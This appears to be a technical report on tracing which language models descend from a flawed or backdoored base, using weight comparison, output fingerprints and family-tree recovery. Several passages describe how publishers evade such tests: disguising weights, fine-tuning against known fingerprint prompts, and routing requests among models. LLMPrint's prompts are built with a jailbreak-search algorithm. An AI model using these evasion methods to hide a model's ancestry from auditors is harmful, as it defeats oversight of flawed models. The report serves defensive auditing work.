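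| Derivative | Modification | Standard deviations | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Continued pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens | 135 | 38% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Conversion to a mixture of experts | 173 | 49% |
| MiniCPM-MoE | Conversion to a mixture of experts | 150 | 42% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Pruning and further training | 298 | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pruning and distillation | 106 | 30% |
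| Llama-3.2-1B | Pruning and distillation | 12 | 3.8% |

Developers convert a model into a mixture of experts by initializing several experts from its feed-forward blocks and continuing training. AWM still matches the result to the original model because it compares embeddings and attention matrices, which the conversion does not split into experts. A match therefore does not show whether the experts inherited a flaw in the original feed-forward blocks.

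Llama-3.2-1B is the weakest case. Its similarity of 3.8% is a twelve-standard-deviation result, but it is only about two percentage points above the highest unrelated pair. A cautious threshold of 10% would miss it, so a threshold just above the highest unrelated score is more useful for tracing a flaw.

The perfect result is less general than it looks. Zeng and colleagues tested their own method, and all 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that most fingerprinting tests use fine-tuned models, which are easier to identify, so these tests may give a false sense of safety. The AWM test includes harder cases, but half of its derivatives were made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adding images and sound, and all of those scored at least 290 standard deviations.

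AWM builds on two earlier methods, HuRef and REEF. HuRef (2024), which has the same lead author as AWM, uses the weights to calculate quantities that don't change when the weights are reordered. REEF (2025) runs both models and uses CKA to compare their internal activations.

Zeng and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. HuRef then found 87% of all derivatives but only half of those with continued pretraining. REEF found 30% of all derivatives. It gave some unrelated pairs similarities above 95%, probably because separately trained models can learn to represent text in similar ways.

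These rates depend heavily on the models in the test. On LeaFBench, another collection of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein report that HuRef found 94% of derivatives and REEF found 63%, at the same false-positive rate. Their own method, MDIR, found every derivative, as AWM did in its test. Neither test shows how often these methods would miss a derivative in a real search, where the investigator does not know which modifications to expect.

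### What weight comparison misses

**Distillation.** Comparing weights can show which model a distilled student's starting weights came from, but not which model was its teacher. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) describes existing fingerprints as "largely ineffective for distillation detection".

Huang and colleagues also criticize text-based fingerprints for failing to distinguish models that combine the same language model with different image components. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for example, both use a Qwen2 language model. Confusing the two is a problem in an ownership dispute over the complete image-and-text model, but the match is useful for tracing a flaw in Qwen2 because both models may have inherited it.

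**Rebuilt vocabularies.** AWM's alignment requires tokens that both models share. It remained effective with about 100 shared tokens, but a developer may also discard the old embeddings and train new ones.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its embeddings with zeros, switched to a different tokenizer and continued training. MDIR finds the rotation that best aligns the two models' embeddings for shared tokens, then measures how close that rotation is to a simple reordering. If c is this closeness and n is the hidden size, the probability of such a match by chance is at most about

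p = n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n! accounts for all the possible orders. With a hidden size of 896, c has to exceed about 102 for the result to be significant. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, so MDIR found no match. After 3.3 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and p had fallen to about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings had to fit the old hidden dimensions because the rest of the model still used them.

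Comparing embeddings can miss a descendant with a rebuilt vocabulary if the new embeddings haven't trained for long enough. An investigator should also compare the attention matrices without aligning them first, because they may still match the base model's if the developer replaced the embeddings but didn't reorder the hidden dimensions.

These tiny probabilities measure only how unlikely the match would be under the assumption that the best alignment between unrelated models is completely random. They do not show which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

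Heavy pruning, which removes most of a model, leaves fewer original weights to compare, and the training that repairs the damage changes those that remain. AWM could barely distinguish Llama-3.2-1B from an unrelated model. Cisco describes cases like its four errors as fundamental limits of comparing two models' weights.

**Deliberate disguise.** Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can change its weights without changing its behavior. Zeng and colleagues tried four kinds of change on five models, and AWM recognized every one, but it was designed to handle these changes. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations might evade MDIR. Failing to find a match is therefore weaker evidence of independence when the publisher has a reason to hide the parent.

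### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but Huawei denied it.

The claim relied on the standard deviations of the attention matrices in each layer. For a model with 48 layers, this reduces hundreds of millions of weights to 48 numbers for each type of matrix. These numbers change slowly during training, so the method can recognize a derivative even after long training. But similar designs and training methods could produce similar patterns in unrelated models, and Zeng and colleagues warn that such statistics may cause false positives.

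At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method found 75% of the derivatives in Zeng and colleagues' test, including 80% of the mixture-of-experts conversions. On LeaFBench, it found 99% of the derivatives. Neither test settles the Pangu case, because the false-positive rate for two large models of similar design may be higher than the average for all unrelated pairs.

In a later analysis, Zhang and Goldstein used MDIR to compare 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE. The February 2026 version of their paper still lists Pangu Pro MoE under "Models of unclear origin", separately from the known derivatives and the independently developed models.

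Huawei published Pangu's weights, so others can compare its individual attention matrices with Qwen's. This would give stronger evidence than comparing the matrices' standard deviations. All ten mixture-of-experts conversions in the AWM test had similarities of at least 42%. A similarity near zero between Pangu and Qwen would be evidence against the claim that Pangu was derived from Qwen, but it would not be conclusive, because Pangu could have had more training than the tested models or undergone changes that AWM does not handle.

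The claim that Pangu was derived from Qwen2.5-14B, even while unresolved, is enough reason to test Pangu for a flaw found in Qwen2.5-14B, but not to describe it publicly as a Qwen derivative.

### What the Nemotron study found

The August 2026 study by Cisco and VAIL used models whose ancestry was already documented. Nvidia built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from weights it had trained itself. Chang and colleagues checked whether the Qwen-based models were unusually similar to Alibaba's Qwen models.

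The weight-based half of the study used the kit's identity score to rank the 184 models in a catalog, then counted how many of each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbors were Qwen models. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalog, so a random selection of 15 would contain 1.8 on average. For the 22 Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, an average of 20.9% of the nearest neighbors were Qwen models, or about three of the 15.

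VAIL's half of the work used model outputs. Its program runs each model on fixed input tokens, records the scores for possible next tokens, and uses them to calculate a linear approximation of the model's behavior. The sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues are the model's fingerprint. VAIL's catalog contained 1,159 models, and the researchers examined the 100 nearest neighbors of each Nemotron model.

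| Nemotron models by starting weights | Qwen neighbors by weights | Qwen neighbors by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the expected order. In the comparison by weights, the Qwen-based models had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbors as the catalog average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). In the comparison by outputs, they had 1.89 times as many (1.53 to 2.24). These intervals may be too narrow, because several Nemotron models are variants from the same series and so are not fully independent.

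Nvidia's own models had no more Qwen neighbors than the catalog average when compared by weights, but more than average when compared by outputs. This difference may also be meaningful, because Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without inheriting any weights. Chang and colleagues caution that the different catalogs, the different fingerprints or chance could also explain it.

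The group averages cannot identify the parent of any single model. When compared by weights, models in the Qwen-based group each had one to five Qwen neighbors out of 15 (7% to 33%). The range was the same for models that Nvidia had built from its own weights. A Nemotron model with three Qwen neighbors could therefore belong to either group.

The percentage is low even for true Qwen descendants, partly because the catalog includes Qwen models of different sizes and generations, most of which are not a given model's parent. The model's nearest neighbors may also include other Nemotron models made from the same Qwen base. To trace a flaw, an investigator would instead check whether each model matches the flawed Qwen checkpoint more closely than it matches other Qwen releases.

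## Finding undeclared descendants from their outputs

When a suspect model is available only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text, outside investigators can't compare its weights with those of the flawed base model. They can still send both models the same prompts and compare the answers, because a derivative usually keeps many of its parent's tendencies, such as which word it most often uses when several would fit.

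How well this works depends on what the API returns. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fingerprints and watermarks, distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from gray-box access, which also exposes limited internal information. In practice, that information is usually the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Suppose two models both answer "cat", but one gives the word a probability of 95% and the other 42%, with "dog" at 38%. The probabilities show that the models differ. With text alone, the investigator would have to repeat the prompt many times and count the answers to detect the difference.

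Asking the model who made it is quicker, but its answer is weak evidence. The provider can dictate the answer in the system prompt, which is hidden instructions added to every request, or fine-tune the model on a few examples that contain a new name. A model can also learn a false name from its training text, such as conversations with another company's chatbot, without containing any of that chatbot's weights. An answer that names the flawed base is a reason to test the model, but naming another company doesn't rule the model out as a descendant.

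### Comparing answers to random prompts

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. They designed it partly for when an audit finds a problem in a base model and an organization has to work out which of its other models came from that base model.

The tester sends both models T short random prompts whose next token is hard to predict. A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless because almost any model continues it with "be". The similarity μ is the share of prompts for which both models' answers start with the same token. If the API picks tokens at random, the tester repeats each prompt and uses the most frequent first token.

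No fixed value of μ proves descent, because a heavily fine-tuned derivative may agree with its parent less often than two unrelated models trained on similar text do. So the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which have similar abilities to the base but are not the suspect's ancestors. The tester counts the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the base significantly more often than with every control.

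Suppose the suspect gives the same first token as the flawed base on 520 of 1,000 prompts. For each control, the tester calculates

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T),

where μᵢ is the suspect's agreement with that control and p is the average of μ and μᵢ. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. These counts are invented:

| Control model | Same first token as the suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
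|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 350 of 1,000 | 7.67 | About 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0167 |
| B | 410 of 1,000 | 4.93 | 0.0000004 | 0.025 |
| A | 430 of 1,000 | 4.03 | 0.00003 | 0.05 |

The limits come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5% however many controls there are. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. All three p-values pass, so the tester concludes that the suspect derives from the base. With only 100 prompts and the same rates, control A would give a z of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.10, and the test would find no link.

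Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. It identified derivatives with a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90%. Precision would probably be lower in a broad search for descendants of a flawed base, because most of the models searched would be unrelated to it. In the larger of the two test collections, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives.

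The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of prompts. If two companies independently train medical models on similar data, the models may agree more with each other than with general-purpose controls. Testing more prompts would then only make the false match look more certain. Using controls from the same specialty reduces this problem.

A control related to the base causes the opposite error by raising the baseline, so that a true derivative no longer stands out. Nikolić and colleagues warn about this, yet their example of suitable controls for Llama-3.2-1B includes Llama-3.2-3B, although Meta made both by pruning larger Llama models. Their test for several possible parents has a similar problem, because the best match must beat every other candidate as well as the controls. If the candidates include both a base and its official instruction-tuned version, the two may score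 almost the same and the test may find no parent. When tracing a flaw, it is safer to test the flawed base alone against unrelated controls.

The test suits a large search because the tester can store the answers of the base and the controls and reuse them for every suspect. Each new suspect requires only its own T queries, or a multiple of that if the API samples at random. The tester can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most, but the statistical guarantee then no longer holds. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect to defeat the test.

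### LLMPrint: prompts tuned to the base model

Random prompts are an inefficient way to recognize a particular base model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which instead searches for prompts that make the base model almost equally likely to choose either of two given words. The model's slight preference for one word depends on small details of its weights, so there is no particular reason to expect an unrelated model to make the same choices.

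The search needs full access to the base model, which an investigator has if the flawed model's weights are public. It starts from pairs of words in the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", each a single token for the base model. For each pair, it adds 20 placeholder tokens to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". It then replaces those tokens one at a time over 1,000 rounds, using an algorithm originally developed to write jailbreaks. The result is usually a meaningless string that pushes the model toward outputting the two words.

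Two loss terms guide the search, and lower values are better. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the base's raw scores, or logits, for the preferred and the other word. The first term makes the prompt specific to the base:

L_u = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻|,

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part rewards a higher score for the preferred word, and the second penalizes a large gap in either direction. With the default setting of α = 0.5, an exact tie gives the lowest loss. A lead of 0.2 for the preferred word raises the loss by only 0.005, whereas a lead of 0.2 for the other word raises it by 0.205. The search therefore tolerates a slight preference in the right direction and avoids the reverse.

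The second term keeps other words from interfering:

L_r = max(0, log Σ e^(zₖ) − z⁺),

where the sum covers every token except the two in the pair. This term is zero when the preferred word is at least as probable as all those other tokens combined. If "cat" has a probability of 42%, "dog" 38% and everything else 20%, there is no penalty. If everything else had 60%, fine-tuning could easily make a third word win. The program minimizes L_u + βL_r, with β normally set to 1.

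The finished fingerprint is a set of 300 prompts with the base's preference on each. To test a suspect, the investigator records its preferences on the same prompts and calculates the share that match the base's. The threshold is the average share for 13 unrelated models plus 1.64 standard deviations. If the unrelated models matched the base on 30% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a suspect would have to match on at least 38.2%.

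With gray-box access, one query per prompt shows which word is more probable. With black-box access, Hu and colleagues sent each prompt 100 times and counted the first tokens, or 30,000 queries per suspect. Even 100 repetitions can rank the words wrongly when they are nearly tied. If the true probabilities are 42% and 38%, this happens nearly a third of the time. The test still works because it combines the answers from 300 prompts.

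### How well LLMPrint works

Hu and colleagues built fingerprints for five base models and tested them on 463 post-trained models (models with further training, such as fine-tunes) and 230 quantized ones. Each suspect derived from one of the five bases and served as an unrelated model for the other four. Combining the results for the five bases gives these totals:

| Suspects | Access | Derivatives found | Range across bases | Highest false-positive rate |
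|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | Gray-box | 438 of 463 (94.6%) | 90.3–96.7% | 0.6% |
| Post-trained | Black-box | 424 of 463 (91.6%) | 86.7–96.1% | 1.5% |
| Quantized | Gray-box | 214 of 230 (93.0%) | 87.5–95.7% | 0.5% |
| Quantized | Black-box | 204 of 230 (88.7%) | 81.2–98.4% | 1.2% |

For most bases the false-positive rate was zero, but the hundreds of unrelated suspects for each base came from only four other models. If LLMPrint can tell Llama-3-8B from Mistral-7B, it can probably also tell it from a hundred Mistral fine-tunes, so testing those fine-tunes adds little evidence about other families. The threshold was 1.64 standard deviations, which about 5% of unrelated models would exceed by chance if their scores followed a normal distribution.

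LLMPrint also found 64 of 70 merges made with Llama-3-8B. On two larger bases, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-14B, it found 89% to 100% of the derivatives with no false positives. When Hu and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens, as some commercial APIs report, it missed one more of 24 quantized Llama models than it otherwise did. Restricting the word pairs to tokens shared by Llama and Mistral hardly changed the results, so the method was not just detecting the tokenizer.

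Many of the missed derivatives had lost general ability. The missed post-trained Mistral models scored about 20 percentage points below their base on a general-knowledge test. Hu and colleagues conclude that damage to the models explains these misses more than a weak fingerprint does. This explanation fits some bases less well, since the missed derivatives of DeepSeek's small distilled model had lost only about 5 points. A damaged model can still carry a backdoor, so these misses may matter more to someone tracing a flaw than to an owner protecting a valuable product.

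Anyone repeating the black-box test needs to decide how to score a suspect that outputs neither word. The published formula treats a tie as a preference for the first word, which is normally the base's preference too, so a model that never produced either word would appear to match. Hu and colleagues report that unrelated models differed from the base on 86% of prompts on average, and derivatives on 40%. A model choosing randomly between the two words would differ on about 50%, so their program may have scored suspects that output neither word differently from the formula. Raising the number of repetitions from 100 to 200 increased the false-positive rate to 9.3%, so anyone who changes that number needs to test unrelated models again.

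A fingerprint takes about 60 hours to build on one graphics card, and the investigator should then keep its prompts private. When Hu and colleagues used the exact prompts and word pairs to fine-tune derivatives to reverse the preferences, LLMPrint detected none of them. When the simulated attacker knew only the general method and had to invent new prompts, LLMPrint still detected 96.7%. Publishing the prompts with the disclosure would let everyone test their own models, but it would also let model publishers evade the test.

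### Results on LeaFBench

Because each research group tests its method on different models, scores from separate papers are hard to compare. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, a common benchmark for copyright audits. It contains 149 model instances built from seven base models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families. The instances include fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, as well as unchanged models running with different system prompts or with retrieval, which adds text from a document collection to the prompt.

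The usual measure is the share of true derivatives that a method finds when its threshold lets through 1% of unrelated pairs. The table combines results from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, and Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*:

| Method | What it compares | Derivatives found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP | Whether prompts tuned on the base produce a chosen string | 22.7% |
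| LLMmap | Answers to a few handwritten prompts, using a trained classifier | 25.3% |
| Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting | Numerical representations of whole answers | 28.2% |
| LLM DNA | A numerical summary of each model's behavior, using a trained classifier | 29.2% |
| Model Equality Testing | The spread of repeated answers | 32.9% |
| ZeroPrint | How answers change when words in the prompt change | 36.6% |
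| SetPrint | How answers change when the prompt contains typing errors | 40.3% |
| REEF (white-box) | Internal activations | 63.4% |

Even the best black-box method, SetPrint, misses about 60% of derivatives. In a search of 10,000 models with 100 true descendants, it would flag about 40 descendants along with 99 unrelated models. REEF does better, but HuRef and MDIR, which compare weights directly, scored far higher in Zhang and Goldstein's LeaFBench results. If the weights are public, there is little reason to rely on outputs.

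These results look much worse than LLMPrint's, but neither paper's comparison includes LLMPrint or Model Provenance Testing. LeaFBench includes harder cases, and most of its black-box scores are for methods limited to 200 queries per model, compared with LLMPrint's 30,000. Hu and colleagues did compare LLMPrint with two methods in the table, using their own collection of Llama-3-8B derivatives. TRAP found 60% of the post-trained models but wrongly flagged 50% of unrelated ones. LLMmap found 79% and wrongly flagged 8%. LLMPrint found 94% with no false positives, which suggests that it is stronger. Testing all three on LeaFBench with the same number of queries would show how much stronger it is.

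**ZeroPrint.** Shao and colleagues argue that the way a model's output changes after a small change to the prompt carries more information about its weights than the output itself. They start with one unit of a neural network, Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W the weight, K a constant and f a curved function that can compress differences between weights. The gradient, or rate of change of Y with respect to X, is W·f′(WX + K), so W also appears outside the function. They prove that the gradient carries more information about W under assumptions that include normally distributed inputs and a first-order approximation. The proof covers only this single unit, so experiments are needed to test whether the idea works for a whole language model.

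Nobody can add a tiny amount to a sentence, so ZeroPrint replaces some words with similar ones. It takes two code-completion prompts, makes four altered versions of each, and sends all ten prompts 20 times. An embedding model converts every prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers. For each altered prompt, the program subtracts the original to get the change in the prompt, Δx, and the change in the average answer, Δy. It then looks for a matrix J for which

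Δy ≈ JΔx.

Estimating a gradient from inputs and outputs alone is called zeroth-order gradient estimation. ZeroPrint averages the matrices from the two original prompts and correlates the result with the base model's. Each matrix J has 589,824 entries, but the program estimates it from only four pairs of changes. It needs a penalty on large entries to get a usable answer, so the fingerprint is a very rough estimate of the true gradient.

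ZeroPrint separates related from unrelated models better when it uses more altered versions of each prompt. Going from four versions to 14 raised its AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, from 0.720 to 0.778. It also raised the number of queries from 200 to 600.

**SetPrint.** Han and colleagues dropped the matrix and compared the changes directly. They made 16 altered prompts by swapping neighboring letters in five words of each. If rᵢ is the change in the base's answer to altered prompt i, scaled to length 1, and sᵢ is the same for the suspect, the score is the average of

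(rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄),

where r̄ and s̄ are each model's average change. Subtracting the averages removes what all the changes have in common, such as a general tendency to respond to typing errors with longer answers. The remaining score is high when the same error affects both models in the same particular way. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's changes so that they no longer corresponded to the base's, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494, about the level of guessing.

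In Han and colleagues' own run, ZeroPrint found 32.0% of derivatives instead of 36.6%, which makes SetPrint's lead over it clearer. The best method also depends on how many false positives are acceptable. LLM DNA found only 29.2% of derivatives at the strict threshold, but its overall AUC of 0.806 was higher than SetPrint's. It might produce a better list when a false positive means only one more test, although its classifier first needs training on models with known ancestry.

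### Fingerprints based on refusals

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) examines how a model represents requests it should refuse. Despite its title, the main method reads internal activations, so it needs the weights.

They run the model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and record its activations at the last token of each. For a layer ℓ, let hₗ be the average for the harmful prompts and sₗ the average for the harmless ones. The refusal vector is the direction from one to the other:

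vₗ = (hₗ − sₗ) / ‖hₗ − sₗ‖.

Xu and Sheng average these vectors over the middle layers and scale the result to length 1 to get the fingerprint. To compare two models, they calculate the cosine similarity of their fingerprints.

In a test of 76 derivatives of six model families, every derivative was most similar to its true family. This is easier than searching a hub, where most models belong to none of the six families. The similarity scores offer some support for a wider search. Quantized copies of seven bases scored at least 0.966 against their parents, fine-tunes scored 0.68 to 0.93, and merges scored 0.67 to 0.79. Eight independently trained models all scored close to zero against one another. The threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest would separate the derivatives from the independent models, but eight models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate for a hub.

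The fingerprint comes from safety training, so later changes to that training can weaken it. Two variants whose developers had broken the safety training scored about 0.5 against their parents, still far above the scores of unrelated models. Xu and Sheng suggest treating such a drop as a sign of tampering. If the flaw is in a model's refusals, the drop could help investigators decide which descendants to test first. The method may work less well for a flawed pretrained base model, because it may have little safety training. If two developers later add their own, their models could have different refusal vectors.

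Pruning weakened the fingerprint more. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B model scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against other derivatives of the same base. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model scored 0.53 to 0.63 against the unpruned ones. Xu and Sheng attribute that score to distillation not preserving the original parameters. But this student model started from Llama's weights, so the remaining similarity probably reflects those weights and is not evidence about R1, the teacher model.

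Xu and Sheng outline ways to use the fingerprint when the weights are private, but have not put them into practice. A provider could publish a short hash of its fingerprint with a cryptographic proof that it came from the real weights, or give the fingerprint to a trusted third party. Both options require the provider's cooperation. Sending harmful prompts to an API and counting refusals is not a substitute, because a separate safety filter may refuse a request before it reaches the model.

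### When unrelated models look related

Any method that compares outputs can produce a false match when a model has learned to resemble the base model but does not descend from it. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with PROSE, a fingerprint that a developer plants before release by training a model to organize its conclusions in particular ways when it answers questions in a chosen field, such as medicine. PROSE can't help trace a model released without the fingerprint. In the study, student models trained on a fingerprinted model's text inherited the fingerprint. Even when only 5% of the training text came from the chosen field, a student showed the fingerprint often enough to pass the test for ownership.

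Natural traits may spread in the same way, which could explain why the Nemotron models that Nvidia trained from its own weights produced outputs resembling Qwen's. Shared public training data can also make models similar when neither developer used the other's model.

Such a match may still be a useful lead, because visible flaws such as censorship can also spread through training text. An investigator should record it as "similar outputs" until there is evidence about the weights.

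### When a real descendant looks unrelated

The software around a model can hide its ancestry even if the weights are unchanged. A system prompt that requires formal answers may make every reply begin the same way, which leaves little for first-token tests to compare. Retrieval adds text to the model's input that the base doesn't receive. If the investigator knows or can guess the system prompt, running the base with the same instructions makes the comparison fairer. An imposed style also affects answers limited to a single word less than it affects answers to open questions.

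Some providers screen incoming prompts, and LLMPrint's strange strings can look like an attack. In a test with two attack detectors, 95% of the prompts got past one and 81% got past the other. The prompts that got through were enough to identify nearly as many derivatives as the full set. Providers may also limit how many queries a customer can send, which affects the 30,000-query version far more than a test with 200 queries.

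Routing can make a descendant harder to detect, because the service sends only some requests to it and the rest to other models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work showing that providers can evade detection by randomly substituting models. In the invented example of Model Provenance Testing, the derivative agreed with the flawed base on 52% of prompts and with the closest control on 43%. Suppose the service sends only a quarter of requests to the derivative, and its other models agree with both the base and that control 43% of the time. The service's overall agreement with the base then falls to about 45%. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value for that control rises to 0.16 and the test finds no link. Several thousand prompts could make the difference detectable again. If the router chooses models by subject, for example by sending all coding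 questions to the derivative, testing each type of request separately would work better.

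## Telling parent from child within a model family

Comparing two models' weights or outputs can show that they are related, but usually not which came first, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. The order matters when a flaw arose in a fine-tune, because that model's descendants can inherit the flaw but its parent and siblings can't. It matters much less if the flaw was already in the original base, because the whole family descends from that base.

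Suppose a family has four models. Developers fine-tuned the base, P, to make Q and R, and someone later fine-tuned Q to make S. The fine-tuning that produced Q also introduced a backdoor. A similarity search starting from Q would list P, R and S, but only S could have inherited the backdoor.

### How MoTHer builds a family tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz et al.) presents MoTHer, a method that uses distances between weights to decide which models to link. For full fine-tunes, it calculates the Euclidean distance between two models' weight matrices in each layer and averages over the layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of links between two models.

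For LoRA fine-tunes, MoTHer uses the rank of the difference between two models' weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in that difference. A rank-8 adapter changes a matrix by rank 8 at most, but two siblings made with such adapters can differ by rank 16, so siblings look further apart than parent and child.

To decide the direction of a link, MoTHer calculates the kurtosis of each layer's weights,

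k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where μ is the layer's average weight and E means the average over all its weights. The score is higher when more weights lie far from the average. Horwitz and colleagues add up the scores of the layers and find that the total rises during general pretraining and falls during fine-tuning for a narrower task. Between a fine-tune and its parent, the model with the higher total is therefore probably the parent. Continued pretraining reverses the rule, so the user has to know which kind of training produced each model.

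MoTHer then gives every possible link a score, where lower is better. The score is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if kurtosis suggests the opposite direction.

In the invented family, the distances are 4 for P–Q, 3 for P–R, 4.5 for P–S, 5 for Q–R, 2 for Q–S and 5.4 for R–S. The kurtosis scores are 4.0 for P, 3.8 for R, 3.7 for Q and 3.6 for S. The penalty is about 0.9 if the average includes each model's zero distance to itself.

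| Proposed parent | Cost as parent of P | Of Q | Of R | Of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Q | 4.9 | – | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| R | 3.9 | 5.0 | – | 5.4 |
| S | 5.4 | 2.9 | 6.3 | – |

Choosing the lowest-scoring parent for each model separately would make Q and S each other's parents, and would do the same for P and R. MoTHer instead looks for a minimum directed spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total score that gives every model except one a single parent and contains no loops. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds this tree by starting from the lowest-scoring links and replacing some of them to break the loops. Here the tree is P→Q, P→R and Q→S, which has a total score of 9.0 and matches the true history.

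One wrong kurtosis score can completely change the list of affected models. If Q scored 4.1, the minimum-weight tree would start at Q, and P, R and S would seem to have inherited the flaw. If S scored 3.75 instead of 3.6, S would become Q's parent and the list would be empty.

### MoTHer's accuracy

Horwitz and colleagues counted a link as correct only if MoTHer chose the right pair of models and the right direction.

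| Test collection | Models | Correct links |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tunes with different ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tunes with the same rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tunes | 105 | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tunes together | 105 | 83% or 90% |
| One tree with five levels | 121 | 79% |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 21 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 | 5 | 3 of 4 |

The paper reports accuracy on the fourth collection as 83% in its results table and 90% in its text. Each collection of 105 models contained five family trees, descended from unrelated image models with the same architecture. MoTHer separated the five families perfectly, but the researchers had told it how many there were. Compression reduced accuracy only slightly. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered it from 89% to 85%, and quantizing half the models to 8 bits lowered it by less than one point.

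All of these are image models, and kurtosis seems to be a much weaker guide for language models. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Witness Overlap* on 160 parent–child pairs from 16 language-model families. It gave the right direction for 74.4% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. For models trained with reinforcement learning or similar alignment methods, it was right 53.3% of the time. The full MoTHer method identified the base in only three of the 16 families. Li and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but these results are too poor for an investigator to rely on kurtosis alone.

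### Using a third model as a witness

Witness Overlap, the method Li and colleagues propose, assumes that an earlier test has already identified the family. To decide which of two models is the parent, it compares both with a third family member, the witness. From model A, it takes the change in weights needed to reach B and the change needed to reach the witness W, and calculates the cosine between them:

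overlap(A; B, W) = (B − A) · (W − A) / (‖B − A‖ ‖W − A‖).

It then does the same from B. The model with the lower overlap is the predicted parent.

This works because separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in unrelated directions. The changes that lead from P to Q and from P to R are therefore nearly perpendicular. From Q, the directions to P and R partly overlap, because reaching either model means undoing Q's fine-tuning. In the invented family, P, Q and R form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, so the overlap is 0 at P and 4/5, or 0.8, at Q. The test correctly identifies P as the parent.

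With one witness, the test correctly told parent from child in 95.3% of the language-model pairs. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. A version that compares only the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix reached 100% with all witnesses, and it identified the base in all 16 families. Testing all 176 models took about eight hours on one graphics card.

A witness that descends from the child can reverse the result. If S is the witness for P and Q, the overlap is 0.89 at P and 0 at Q, which makes Q look like the parent. Li and colleagues tested mostly direct children of a base, where this problem seldom arises, but their errors include OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, which they treat as two children of Qwen3-8B. The names suggest that the first was trained from the second, in which case the error came from treating a chain as a pair of siblings.

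An investigator who knows the family's base can use it as the witness instead. With P as the witness for Q and S, the overlap is 0 at Q and 0.45 at S, which correctly identifies Q as the parent. Li and colleagues applied a related calculation, also with a known base, to five chains of three successive fine-tunes and recovered the right order every time.

Siblings are harder to recognize. For Q and R, witness P gives high overlaps at both ends, 0.8 and 0.6, which suggests that neither descends from the other. But the cutoff for "high" has to be set using other families. Li and colleagues' version of this check had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, the average of its success rates on sibling pairs and parent–child pairs. That is too low to justify removing a model from the search without also testing it for the flaw.

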